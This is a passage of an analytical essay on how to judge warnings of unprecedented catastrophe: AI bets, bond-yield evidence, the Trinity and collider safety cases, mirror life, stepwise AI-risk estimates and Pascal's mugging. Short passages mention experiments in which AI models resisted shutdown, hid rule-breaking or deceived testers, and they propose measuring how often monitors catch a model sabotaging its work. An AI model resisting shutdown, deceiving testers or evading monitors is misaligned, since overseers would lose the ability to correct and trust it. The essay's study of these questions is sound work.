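In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, exactly the threshold for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the olympiad's graders certified Google's result, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers. A commenter on Christiano's post later reported that Christiano had confirmed Yudkowsky's win. However, neither system solved the sixth and hardest problem, and Christiano had given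 AI only a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem at any of the four olympiads.

The bet was about the pace of AI, and even on that question the result is hard to interpret. Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the five solved problems were easy to medium and that AI systems already performed at about that level, so solving them was only incremental progress. Both judgements are reasonable, because much of the surprise for someone forecasting in 2022 had already come in 2024, when Google scored 28.

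Christiano and Yudkowsky had looked for a wager closer to their real disagreement. Yudkowsky thought the world economy was more likely to double within four years, before the world ended, on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano was happy to bet on it, but Yudkowsky could win only when the end was so near that four more years of growth no longer seemed possible. They found no claim they could settle earlier that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely.

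### Feast or famine

Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that covers both good and bad outcomes. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, it is plausible that inflation-adjusted world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. The loser pays after the result is known, so Karnofsky should accept if he thinks his chance of winning is more than about 17 percent.

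For Karnofsky to win his bet with Caplan, world output would have to quadruple in 20 years, which means growing by about 7 percent a year. Karnofsky believes that his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period, so a win would be strong evidence that Caplan was wrong to expect AI to spread slowly, like electricity. It wouldn't necessarily be evidence of danger, because a boom would also fit the views of people who expect AI to go well. Output that AIs produce for their own purposes also counts towards the total.

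Caplan's bet with Karnofsky can't pay out on extinction, because it is void if either man dies. Karnofsky can collect on a disaster only if it halves the world economy and leaves both of them alive. Caplan also judges the bet, so the result depends on his honesty, though Karnofsky evidently trusts him.

### Reading doom in market prices

Investors bet far more on the future than any of these people do. Some people who fear AI say they backed their view by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. An essay on the blog Strange Loop Canon replies that this is a bet on AI being important, not deadly. People who expect the public to become frightened before the catastrophe could bet on a market crash, but they might run out of money while they wait. The essay concludes that there is no market bet to make if the catastrophe comes without any warning that others recognise.

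Interest rates look more promising, because lenders and borrowers are in much the same position as Caplan and Yudkowsky. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), three economists argue that people save less if they expect either to be much richer or to be dead. Lenders then have to offer them more interest. In a standard model, approximately:

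real interest rate = impatience + annual risk of extinction + *γ* × growth in consumption

Here *γ* measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If *γ* is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 5 percent a year increases the interest rate by 3 percentage points, and so does a new extinction risk of 3 percent a year. The rate can therefore suggest that investors expect something extreme, but it can't show whether they expect it to be good or bad.

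In their original post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. In support, the later paper reports that higher real yields on inflation-linked bonds were followed by faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. These data cover only two or three decades, during which growth never came close to the 30 percent a year that the paper considers.

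Low interest rates are stronger evidence against very high estimates of extinction risk than against moderate ones. If investors thought extinction within ten years was 50 percent likely, the risk would add nearly 7 percentage points to the interest rate. A 10 percent chance over the same period would add only about 1 point, which investors' views about inflation or government debt could easily hide.

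Other economists question whether AI would raise rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If it brings new goods that people badly want, for example, they may have good reason to save for them. Maresca (2025) found that rates could rise well before any breakthrough, as households compete to own wealth when it arrives. In a model he published a year later, the safe interest rate instead falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In that model, AI can enrich some investors while leaving the people whose saving sets the safe rate worse off. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that Federal Reserve policymakers also disagree about AI's effect on rates.

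Recent bond prices did not move in the direction the simple theory predicts. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading companies released AI models. Average yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 dates when forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for general AI earlier.

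In the simplest model, each release made investors expect consumption to grow 0.049 percentage points a year more slowly, or lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or did some of both. The second figure adds up to nearly 3 points over 30 releases, which Andrews and Farboodi consider surprisingly large. They discuss other explanations, such as wealthy investors saving more of their gains from AI, and say they can't tell from their data which is right. Their extreme outcomes include human extinction and an economy so rich that nobody needs more money. A bond would be worthless to its owner in either case, so even if the simplest model is right, the fall in yields could mean that investors thought extinction less likely or that they thought unlimited wealth less likely.

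## Evidence that does not need a precedent

Bets and bond prices can at best show what people believe about a catastrophe, not whether they have good reasons to believe it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor recognise three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers. The second is to reason from a model of the situation. Sherlock Holmes has no statistics on thieves, but he deduces that one is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and so puts the chance of catching him at exactly two-thirds. The third is to rely on personal judgement, which is all a forecaster has without a count or a trusted model.

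Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI all rest on personal judgement. Some people have tried to model when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain, but those models don't estimate whether anyone would lose control of it. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the 75th-percentile estimate of the risk among AI specialists was 12 percent, at least a hundred times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters.

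A model can still be useful without describing the whole event. It may be enough to show that one necessary step can't happen, or that if it could, it would already have happened somewhere we could see it. Physicists have used both kinds of argument against fears that an experiment would destroy the world.

### Igniting the atmosphere

Before the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released enough energy to heat the neighbouring air, the reaction could spread around the planet. The calculation that survives is by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, who wrote it up in 1946, after the test. On Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein says the earlier reasoning was probably similar, though he isn't certain. The 1946 argument runs roughly as follows:

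1. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy.
2. Hot electrons radiate energy away, and most of this radiation escapes because air is transparent.
3. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists assumed that practically every sufficiently energetic collision would cause a reaction.
4. Even on that assumption, the air would lose energy faster than it gained it.

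Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that the losses "always overcompensate the gains". They calculated a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, not a probability of disaster, so the result could be checked without any record of planets igniting.

The three physicists were less sure than this suggests. They concluded that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, so further work was highly desirable. In October 1945 Teller had written that the risk was greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. Wellerstein suspects that Teller was exaggerating the old uncertainty to make his new confidence more persuasive.

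Later work greatly strengthened the conclusion. Weapon designers found it hard to start a large fusion reaction even on purpose. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain one. Igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) as they contain.

The people who raised this fear had no record of predicting such disasters, and Enrico Fermi was joking when he offered to take bets on the end of the world. Their colleagues could still examine the fear because it rested on a specific mechanism whose parts physicists understood.

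### Black holes and old stars

The Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together, raised a similar worry because some theories with extra dimensions of space implied that it might make microscopic black holes. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, by a process Stephen Hawking had predicted. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, found the case for evaporation very strong, but asked what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate.

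Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, hit the Earth with collision energies above 100 teraelectronvolts, and the collider was designed for 14. So nature has been running the experiment for billions of years. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while a few of those made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. The Earth's survival is therefore not enough to show that the collider is safe. Giddings and Mangano filled the gap in stages:

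1. A black hole with an electric charge would slow down and stop inside the Earth even if a cosmic ray had made it. The Earth is still here, so charged black holes must be harmless.
2. To be dangerous, a black hole would have to lose its charge and yet not evaporate. Both processes follow from similar quantum principles, so a black hole that did one should also do the other.
3. Suppose a stable, uncharged black hole forms anyway. How fast it grows depends on the distance below which gravity becomes much stronger than usual. If that distance is under about 20 nanometres, the black hole would not grow significantly before the Sun died.
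4. If the distance is over about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars. Astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

The two ranges overlap, so together the last two steps cover every possible distance. When Giddings and Mangano were unsure of a quantity, they assumed the worst, such as the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star. They also checked neutron stars, which are denser than white dwarfs, but strong magnetic fields can slow the incoming cosmic rays too much for a fair comparison. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the proof depended on eight white dwarfs with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field.

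Collisions like those in the collider had happened before, so someone who counted only earlier colliders would have missed the best evidence. The evidence from white dwarfs also avoids the bias that arises because nobody survives to count a disaster that kills everyone. If black holes had been destroying distant stars, people would still have been here to notice that the stars were missing.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

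In 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman worried that an underwater bomb test might set off fusion in the sea. He admitted that nuclear physics was not his field, so he couldn't find a mistake in the calculations. He objected that nobody has enough imagination to foresee everything that might happen in new territory.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this kind of worry into arithmetic. Suppose a safety study puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the probability if the study's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

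P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The risk from a flawed argument is then 1 in 1 million, while the risk from a sound one is about 1 in 1 billion. The total is about a thousand times the study's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

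A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Physicists make serious mistakes too. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons because their model left out reactions in one form of lithium. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

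A flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean that the danger is real. The safety case for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in the United States, was also flawed, because it overlooked the selection effect behind the anthropic shadow. The machine ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed. When they corrected for the effect, they found a risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit of two in a billion.

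This matters for P(*X* | not *A*), the hardest number to estimate. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider, and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and they thought it overconfident to assume this without a substantive argument. Many physicists would presumably put that chance far lower, because they would have thought disaster very unlikely even without the safety study. The formula can't settle that disagreement, because estimating P(*X* | not *A*) means returning to the starting probability of disaster, without the study's argument.

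Some probability estimates are too small to believe. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at a conference in Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the reasoning behind such an estimate had only a one in a million chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant only a one in a million chance of disaster, theresulting probability of disaster would be 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times as large as 10⁻⁴⁰.

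Combining independent arguments can reduce the danger from mistakes. If two independent arguments each have a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for building their case this way. The stages about charge and evaporation protect against mistakes even better than independent arguments would. If the quantum principles behind both stages are wrong, black holes may not evaporate, but they probably won't lose their charge either, in which case the Earth's survival shows that they are harmless.

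The correction also applies to people who are very confident of doom. Suppose an argument implies a 99 percent chance that AI will kill everyone, but there is a 20 percent chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 10 percent. The overall risk is then about 81 percent. If a sceptic's argument puts the risk at one in a million, but she allows a 5 percent chance that it is flawed and a 2 percent risk of extinction if so, her estimate should rise to about 0.1 percent. Allowing for mistakes changes extreme estimates most and makes little difference to someone who was already at 10 percent.

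### Mirror life

Physicists used these arguments to dismiss two fears, and biologists have since used similar reasoning to raise another. Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left hand and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and most of their key sugars are right-handed. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would have all of this reversed.

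*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues), published in *Science* in December 2024 with a 299-page technical report, warned against making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* counts 38 scientists behind the warning. Enzymes and immune defences recognise molecules by shape, so the many mirror molecules that chemists have already made tend to resist breakdown and escape the immune system. The scientists infer that a whole mirror bacterium might escape the defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check. It would find fewer nutrients it could use, but a sufficiently robust one might still spread.

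The warning about mirror life rests on a mechanism whose parts biologists can test without building the dangerous organism. It had no precedent or record of correct predictions to support it, and nobody had to bet on it. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that the case relies largely on existing experiments and established biology. The scientists who issued the warning also published their analysis at enough length for other specialists to look for mistakes.

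Several of the authors had themselves regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their research, and changed their minds after doing the analysis. If, to use invented numbers, researchers with such a goal would turn against it 50 percent of the time when the danger was real and 5 percent of the time when it wasn't, their change of mind would have a likelihood ratio of 10. The true ratio could be much lower, since scientists who remained unconvinced had no reason to sign, and we can't tell from a list of 38 names how many of them there were. Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers have also warned about their own field, so this kind of testimony isn't unique to mirror life.

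Evidence that mirror molecules are hard to recognise doesn't settle how dangerous a mirror bacterium would be. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, from the Russian-language outlet kz24.news, reports that British scientific advisers accepted that a mirror structure might help a bacterium evade the immune system, but noted that the same structure might also interfere with some of the ways bacteria infect cells. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) attributes the push to ban or heavily restrict the research to only some of the scientists who expect mirror life to become possible.

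The warning prompted further discussion and policy work. The people who issued it helped plan meetings for 2025 in France, Britain and Singapore to examine their findings, according to *mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024). In 2026, kz24.news reports, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that mirror cells could in some scenarios spread past natural barriers, with potentially catastrophic results. In July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone from creating mirror life, and on 28 September specialists met at the National University of Singapore. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, written for RAND, Glickstein (2026) says scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to thirty years.

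This attention shows that scientists and advisers will examine a warning that fails all three credibility tests if it includes something else they can check. It isn't evidence that a mirror bacterium would be deadly. The request was also easier to consider than those made by most people who warn about AI. The Straits Times describes proposals that would allow useful mirror molecules, such as those for drugs, and restrict work towards a living mirror cell, which nobody expects to have for at least a decade.

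### Dividing the risk from AI into steps

AI has no equivalent of the white dwarfs, and its behaviour is harder to predict than the shape of a molecule. One alternative is to divide the question into parts. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne begin with how humanity might survive, because they think it too easy to dismiss stories of destruction as speculation. They describe four ways:

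- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance that each one fails, given that those before it have failed, and multiply the four numbers. Destruction here includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The table shows the chance of success that each of five imaginary people assigns to each step.

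| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist gives each step nine times the pessimist's chance of success, and so gives destruction a probability 6,561 times lower. (Cappelen and colleagues call this a difference in the chance of survival, but those chances, 99.99 and 34.4 percent, differ only about threefold.) Cappelen and colleagues conclude that a risk of at least 5 percent is hard to avoid. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80 percent chance of success must give alignment and oversight a combined chance of more than 75 percent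 to keep the risk below 5 percent.

These figures cover a few thousand years, so we can't compare them directly with estimates for 2100. Even a small annual risk adds up over that time. If oversight had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing catastrophically each year, humanity would have only about a 14 percent chance of surviving 2,000 years. Cappelen and colleagues use this kind of accumulation to argue that oversight is unlikely to last. They also think safety methods will sometimes fall behind new capabilities, even if they are ahead most of the time.

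Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects that the four ways to survive are not independent. He acknowledges that the formula doesn't assume they are, because each estimate already supposes that the earlier steps failed. But people tend to fill in the numbers without accounting for those failures. Someone who knows nothing about the steps might give each one a 50 percent chance of success and get a 6.25 percent chance of destruction. Yet one of the best ways to oversee powerful AI may be to use other, aligned AI, which won't work if alignment has failed. If half the possible oversight methods depend on aligned AI, oversight's chance of success falls from 50 to 25 percent, and the chance of destruction rises to 9.4 percent. If some methods also depend on a successful ban, Grossi gets 10.4 percent.

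The effect can be much larger if one hidden fact affects every step. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the world is as safe as the strong optimist thinks and a 50 percent chance that it is as dangerous as the pessimist thinks. Each step on its own has a 50 percent chance of success, but the chance of destruction is halfway between 0.01 and 65.6 percent, or about 33 percent. The formula gives the same answer if the chance of failure at each step takes the earlier failures into account. Each failure is further evidence that we live in the dangerous world, so the chances of failure at the four steps are 50, 82, 89 and 90 percent.

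Grossi also says the risk could be lower, because there may be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. If there are four more, each with a 50 percent chance of working, the moderate optimist's 6.25 percent falls to 0.39 percent. That is about a twenty-seventh of Grossi's highest figure, though both figures come from someone who claims to know nothing about any step.

Every number in the table is still a personal judgement, so dividing the risk into steps doesn't provide the trusted model that Narayanan and Kapoor asked for. But it does show what someone would have to believe to hold a given estimate. The median sceptic in the 2023 search for cruxes, for example, thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, but put the risk of an existential catastrophe at only 0.12 percent. If AI that capable would also be powerful enough to destroy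 humanity, the sceptic must think alignment or oversight has about a 99.9 percent chance of preventing catastrophe until 2100. That claim is more specific than a low overall estimate, and other people can ask for the evidence behind it.

### From the laboratory to extinction

Some of that evidence might come from experiments on AI systems, such as those in which models resisted shutdown or hid rule-breaking. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes the main objection to using them this way. In early 2020, epidemiologists could use data on hospital cases to model how deadly Covid-19 was, then check the results against actual deaths. No comparable model converts the rate at which an AI deceives its testers into a probability of extinction. Someone who puts that probability at 15 percent has added judgements about how future systems will behave and how governments will respond.

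The essay goes further, arguing that such a number can't be wrong about the world because no single outcome would refute it. But the same is true of any single probability forecast, such as a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow.

Price thinks AI differs from *Challenger* only in degree here, because people who manage risks must often rely on imprecise, disputed probabilities from expert judgement. He is right that rough estimates can be useful. But the shuttle's engineers could inspect the boosters from earlier flights and test the seals. They also understood how a damaged seal could destroy a shuttle much better than anyone understands how a deceptive model could destroy humanity.

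The missing model is a problem for low estimates too. A sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million has to extrapolate from laboratory results, just as someone who says 15 percent does. A reader made a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor: if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI is likely to increase it.

Researchers could still supply parts of such a model. They might, for example, tell an AI to sabotage its work, measure how often a monitoring system catches it, and use the result as a first estimate of how well oversight works. If the monitor caught 99 attempts in 100, that would be useful evidence about today's systems. To apply that figure to a much more capable AI, researchers would also need a rule for how the catch rate changes with capability, and they would have to test that rule on several generations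 of systems before anyone had good reason to trust it.

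## The objection that lower standards admit every doomsday claim

Someone who thinks the usual credibility tests are unfair to one-shot risks will probably want to relax them. A sceptic may agree that the tests work badly for such risks and still refuse, because without them there might be nothing to keep out any prophet or crank with a frightening story. This is the *floodgates objection*:

1. Suppose that a non-negligible chance of an enormous harm is enough reason to act on a warning.
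2. Anyone can invent a warning that meets this condition. Enormous harms cost nothing to imagine, and it is hard to prove that the chance of one is negligible.
3. Some of these warnings call for opposite actions. If one person warns that humanity will die unless it stops building AI, another can warn that it will die unless it builds AI faster.
4. People can't obey both, so the condition in step 1 doesn't tell them what to do.

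AI is a real example of the conflict in step 3. Cowen thinks it could help with other existential risks, in which case stopping it would be dangerous too. Most of the argument is about step 2.

### From Pascal's Wager to Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that if there is any chance that God exists and rewards believers with eternal happiness, the infinite reward outweighs anything a person gives up by believing. Critics reply that there are many possible gods and some might punish belief, such as Yudkowsky's "Professor God", who lets only atheists into heaven. If every possible god has an opposite, and all infinite rewards are the same size, the possibilities cancel and the wager gives no reason to choose belief over disbelief.

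Yudkowsky noticed that this reply fails when the numbers are finite. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), he imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. Two arrows would give about 7.6 trillion, three would give a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and four give a far larger number still. Each arrow takes only a moment to add, so the threat can grow much faster than our doubts about it. We can also imagine a mugger who will kill the same number of people if we *do* pay, but the two threats cancel only if they are exactly equally likely. Otherwise, even a tiny difference in likelihood outweighs everything else we care about.

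Yudkowsky would rather doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, but he could not satisfactorily explain why refusing was right. One of his guesses was that he instinctively resisted arguments that "anyone could make", which is essentially the objection that lower standards would admit every doomsday claim.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, uses smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal magically produced days of happiness in return for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to him. Pascal puts the chance that the man can and will deliver on any promise he makes at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion days, so Pascal's expected gain is

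1,000 quadrillion / 10 quadrillion − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal can't find a mistake and gives the mugger his wallet. Yet he had earlier considered a promise to repay 2,000 times the money less credible than a promise to repay ten times. If he had kept lowering the probability at least as fast as the promises grew, no single promise would have been worth the wallet.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, think it would be ad hoc to choose probabilities just so that Pascal keeps his wallet. Their "many muggers" reply is that some other magician might reward Pascal for refusing, and he has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his promise. He overlooked the possibility only because nobody had described it to him. On this view, we can ignore a tiny probability when an equally likely opposite outcome cancels it out, but not merely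 because it is tiny. A short drive, for example, has a very small chance of making the climate worse and an even smaller chance of making it better. Those chances don't cancel out, so the driver should count the difference.

Hiller and Hasan also treat the mugger's request for Pascal's wallet as evidence against his claim, because anyone who could hand out quadrillions of happy days would have little need for it. If, to use invented figures, 1 in 1,000 real magicians and half of all impostors would ask for a wallet, the request has a likelihood ratio of 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002, so Pascal should believe the man less after hearing it.

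This weakens step 2 of the floodgates objection, because a made-up warning is no more credible than its opposite unless evidence favors one of them. But the same reply could also justify dismissing some warnings that people take seriously. Hiller and Hasan think that at least some tiny risks to people in the far future cancel out in this way.

### Thorstad's naming game

Thorstad directs a version of the objection at longtermists, who think that the effects of our actions on the far future matter enormously. Many of them rely on the *time of perils* hypothesis that extinction risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. Without that fall, there may be no vast future to protect. If the risk stayed at 10 percent per century, for instance, humanity could expect to last only about ten more centuries. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) argues that the hypothesis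 is probably false.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2025) answered in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that critics can't dismiss a high-stakes claim just because it is probably false. Even a 1 percent chance of an enormous future makes the expected stakes enormous, unless some opposite possibility cancels it. Critics would have to show that the chance is vanishingly small.

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, describes a gambit used to defend claims that critics call implausible and unsupported. Instead of supplying evidence, defenders answer that the claim surely deserves some modest probability, which is all they need. Thorstad points out that anyone can use the same reply to defend other claims. In his "time of carols", everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols without end. In his "time of Carol", a dictator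 of that name tortures all living beings for a very long time. The sensible response is to call both wildly implausible, not to invent a kind dictator called Darryl to balance them. But then we are comparing how plausible the claims are, which the gambit was supposed to let us avoid.

He adds that tiny probabilities are normal. Specific claims about the long-term future mostly exclude one another, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100 percent, and at most a hundred of them can have a 1 percent chance each. Thorstad would readily give the time of carols a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The versions of the time of perils that produce the largest estimates of value combine four claims:

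- The risk of existential catastrophe is now very high, for example 10 to 20 percent this century.
- It will fall quickly within a few centuries.
- The fall will be by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000.
- The risk will then stay low for a million or even a billion years.

Thorstad does not find it obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1 percent, or even near 10⁻¹⁵. But multiplying the probabilities of the four claims gives a number as small as 10⁻¹⁵ only if at least one of them is already very improbable. If each claim had a 30 percent chance given the ones before it, all four would have a 0.8 percent chance of being true. For four equal chances to multiply to 10⁻¹⁵, each would have to be about 1 in 5,600.

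His strongest point is about repeating the gambit. A blogger called Bentham's Bulldog calculates that, given even a 0.01 percent chance of 10⁵² future people, reducing extinction risk by 1 in 10²⁰ is worth 10²⁸ lives. If the argument needed twelve more claims, each with a 1 percent chance of being true, the expected value would still be 10,000 lives, but the chance that all twelve were true would be 10⁻²⁴. The philosopher Bradley Monton recommends ignoring probabilities below 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the chance that even eight such claims were all true would be below that.

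These probabilities multiply only if the argument needs every claim. If any one of several claims is enough, they roughly add, so five separate routes to catastrophe with a 1 percent chance each give a total of nearly 5 percent. Chappell means this second structure when he writes that high stakes need only one way in. A warning about AI has both structures, because AI might escape control in many ways, but any catastrophe also requires that safeguards fail and that people don't recover.

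### Chappell's replies

Chappell first complains that Thorstad misrepresents him. He says he used 1 percent to explain how expected value works, not to persuade anyone who thinks the real figure is negligible. Thorstad replied that his academic readers know how uncertainty works and that he leaves them to choose their own probabilities. In the comments on Thorstad's essay, David Mathers granted that the 2022 paper doesn't clearly distinguish "unlikely" from "negligible", but doubted that Thorstad had really confused them. Mathers suspects that the time of perils may be more probable than Thorstad thinks, though he isn't sure.

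Their deeper disagreement is about starting probabilities. Thorstad says strong claims about the future get a trivial probability by default, until someone provides an extended argument for a higher one. Chappell answers that people reasonably differ about which claims are strong. He thinks Thorstad rules out interstellar colonisation for the next two thousand years, and he finds that implausible. Neither can treat his own starting point as the default, and whoever wants to change the other's mind has to give reasons.

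That seems right, but a prophet could say it too. Chappell replies that he need not give every claim a 1 percent probability. He dismisses Pascal's mugger because he thinks the mugger's claim is vanishingly unlikely to be true, and he finds the time of carols much less credible than the time of perils. Most people would agree, but he can't persuade someone who finds an AI takeover as silly as the time of carols by appealing to his own sense of what is credible.

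Mathers gives two reasons that such a person could examine. The time of carols is a far more specific prediction than extinction, just as "a crate-stacking robot nicknamed Carol will be on Mars in 2120" is more specific than "there will be cars on Mars in 2120". People also generally want to stay alive, so they have a lasting motive to reduce the risk of extinction, while hardly anyone wants endless carols.

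A commenter on Chappell's post, tobycrisford, defended very low probabilities in another way. He argued that anyone who thinks a vast future reasonably likely must think extinction extremely unlikely in each distant century, which sounds just as overconfident as dismissing the vast future. He withdrew the argument when he realised that the risk could fall slowly. If the risk is 1/*n* in century *n*, starting with the second, the chance of surviving *N* centuries is 1/*N*, and the expected length of the future is infinite without anyone having to claim an absurdly low risk. But that expectation comes from ever smaller chances of ever longer futures, so it will not persuade people who refuse to pay the mugger.

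Another commenter, TFD, pointed out that many moderate harms could together cancel a vast benefit, even if no single harm is its exact opposite, so nobody knows the total without looking at the other possibilities. Chappell answered that finite creatures need rules of thumb.

He also compares precaution with insurance. In *x-risk agnosticism* he writes that if he lived near a nuclear power plant, he would put the chance of a catastrophic failure in his lifetime below 1 in 1,000 and would still want the plant to employ safety engineers. He puts the risk of a global existential catastrophe this century at 0.1 to 5 percent, leaning towards 1 percent, though he admits that these are "basically made-up numbers". He gets them by spreading his confidence over several methods of estimation, some of which give high estimates. A method that implies a 20 percent risk adds one percentage point even if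 he gives it only 5 percent of his confidence.

The nuclear plant example shows that it can be reasonable to pay for protection against something that probably won't happen, but not which unlikely events are worth the money. Anyone who gave a prophet's method a 5 percent chance of being right would also end up with an alarming total. Franklin remarks in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory* that philosophers feel free to invent "what-ifs" about gods with strange motives, but that safety engineers at nuclear plants can't allow themselves to do the same. The engineers evidently have some way of deciding which scenarios to study.

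### Percentages and vanishing odds

Chappell's 1 percent is a hundred trillion times as large as Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal’s mugging* objects that people sometimes apply the label to any high-stakes argument, whatever the probability. With about eight billion people alive, even the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent for extinction caused by AI means an expected loss of about 30 million lives. A person can care about that loss without believing in the time of perils or in 10⁵² future people.

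Critics answer that they doubt the percentages themselves. Thorstad finds the claim of a significant near-term risk from AI implausible and poorly supported, and Narayanan and Kapoor think all such estimates rest on personal judgement. A mugger could also claim a 5 percent probability, so the figure alone doesn't make a warning credible.

So a published percentage isn't enough by itself to justify treating a warning as serious. But a critic who compares a 3 percent estimate to Pascal's mugging is claiming that the true probability is tiny, and that claim also needs support. Even the median sceptic in the 2023 search for cruxes gave a probability of 0.12 percent, or about 1 in 800, which is higher than Chappell's figure for the nuclear plant.

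### A standard between precedent and mere possibility

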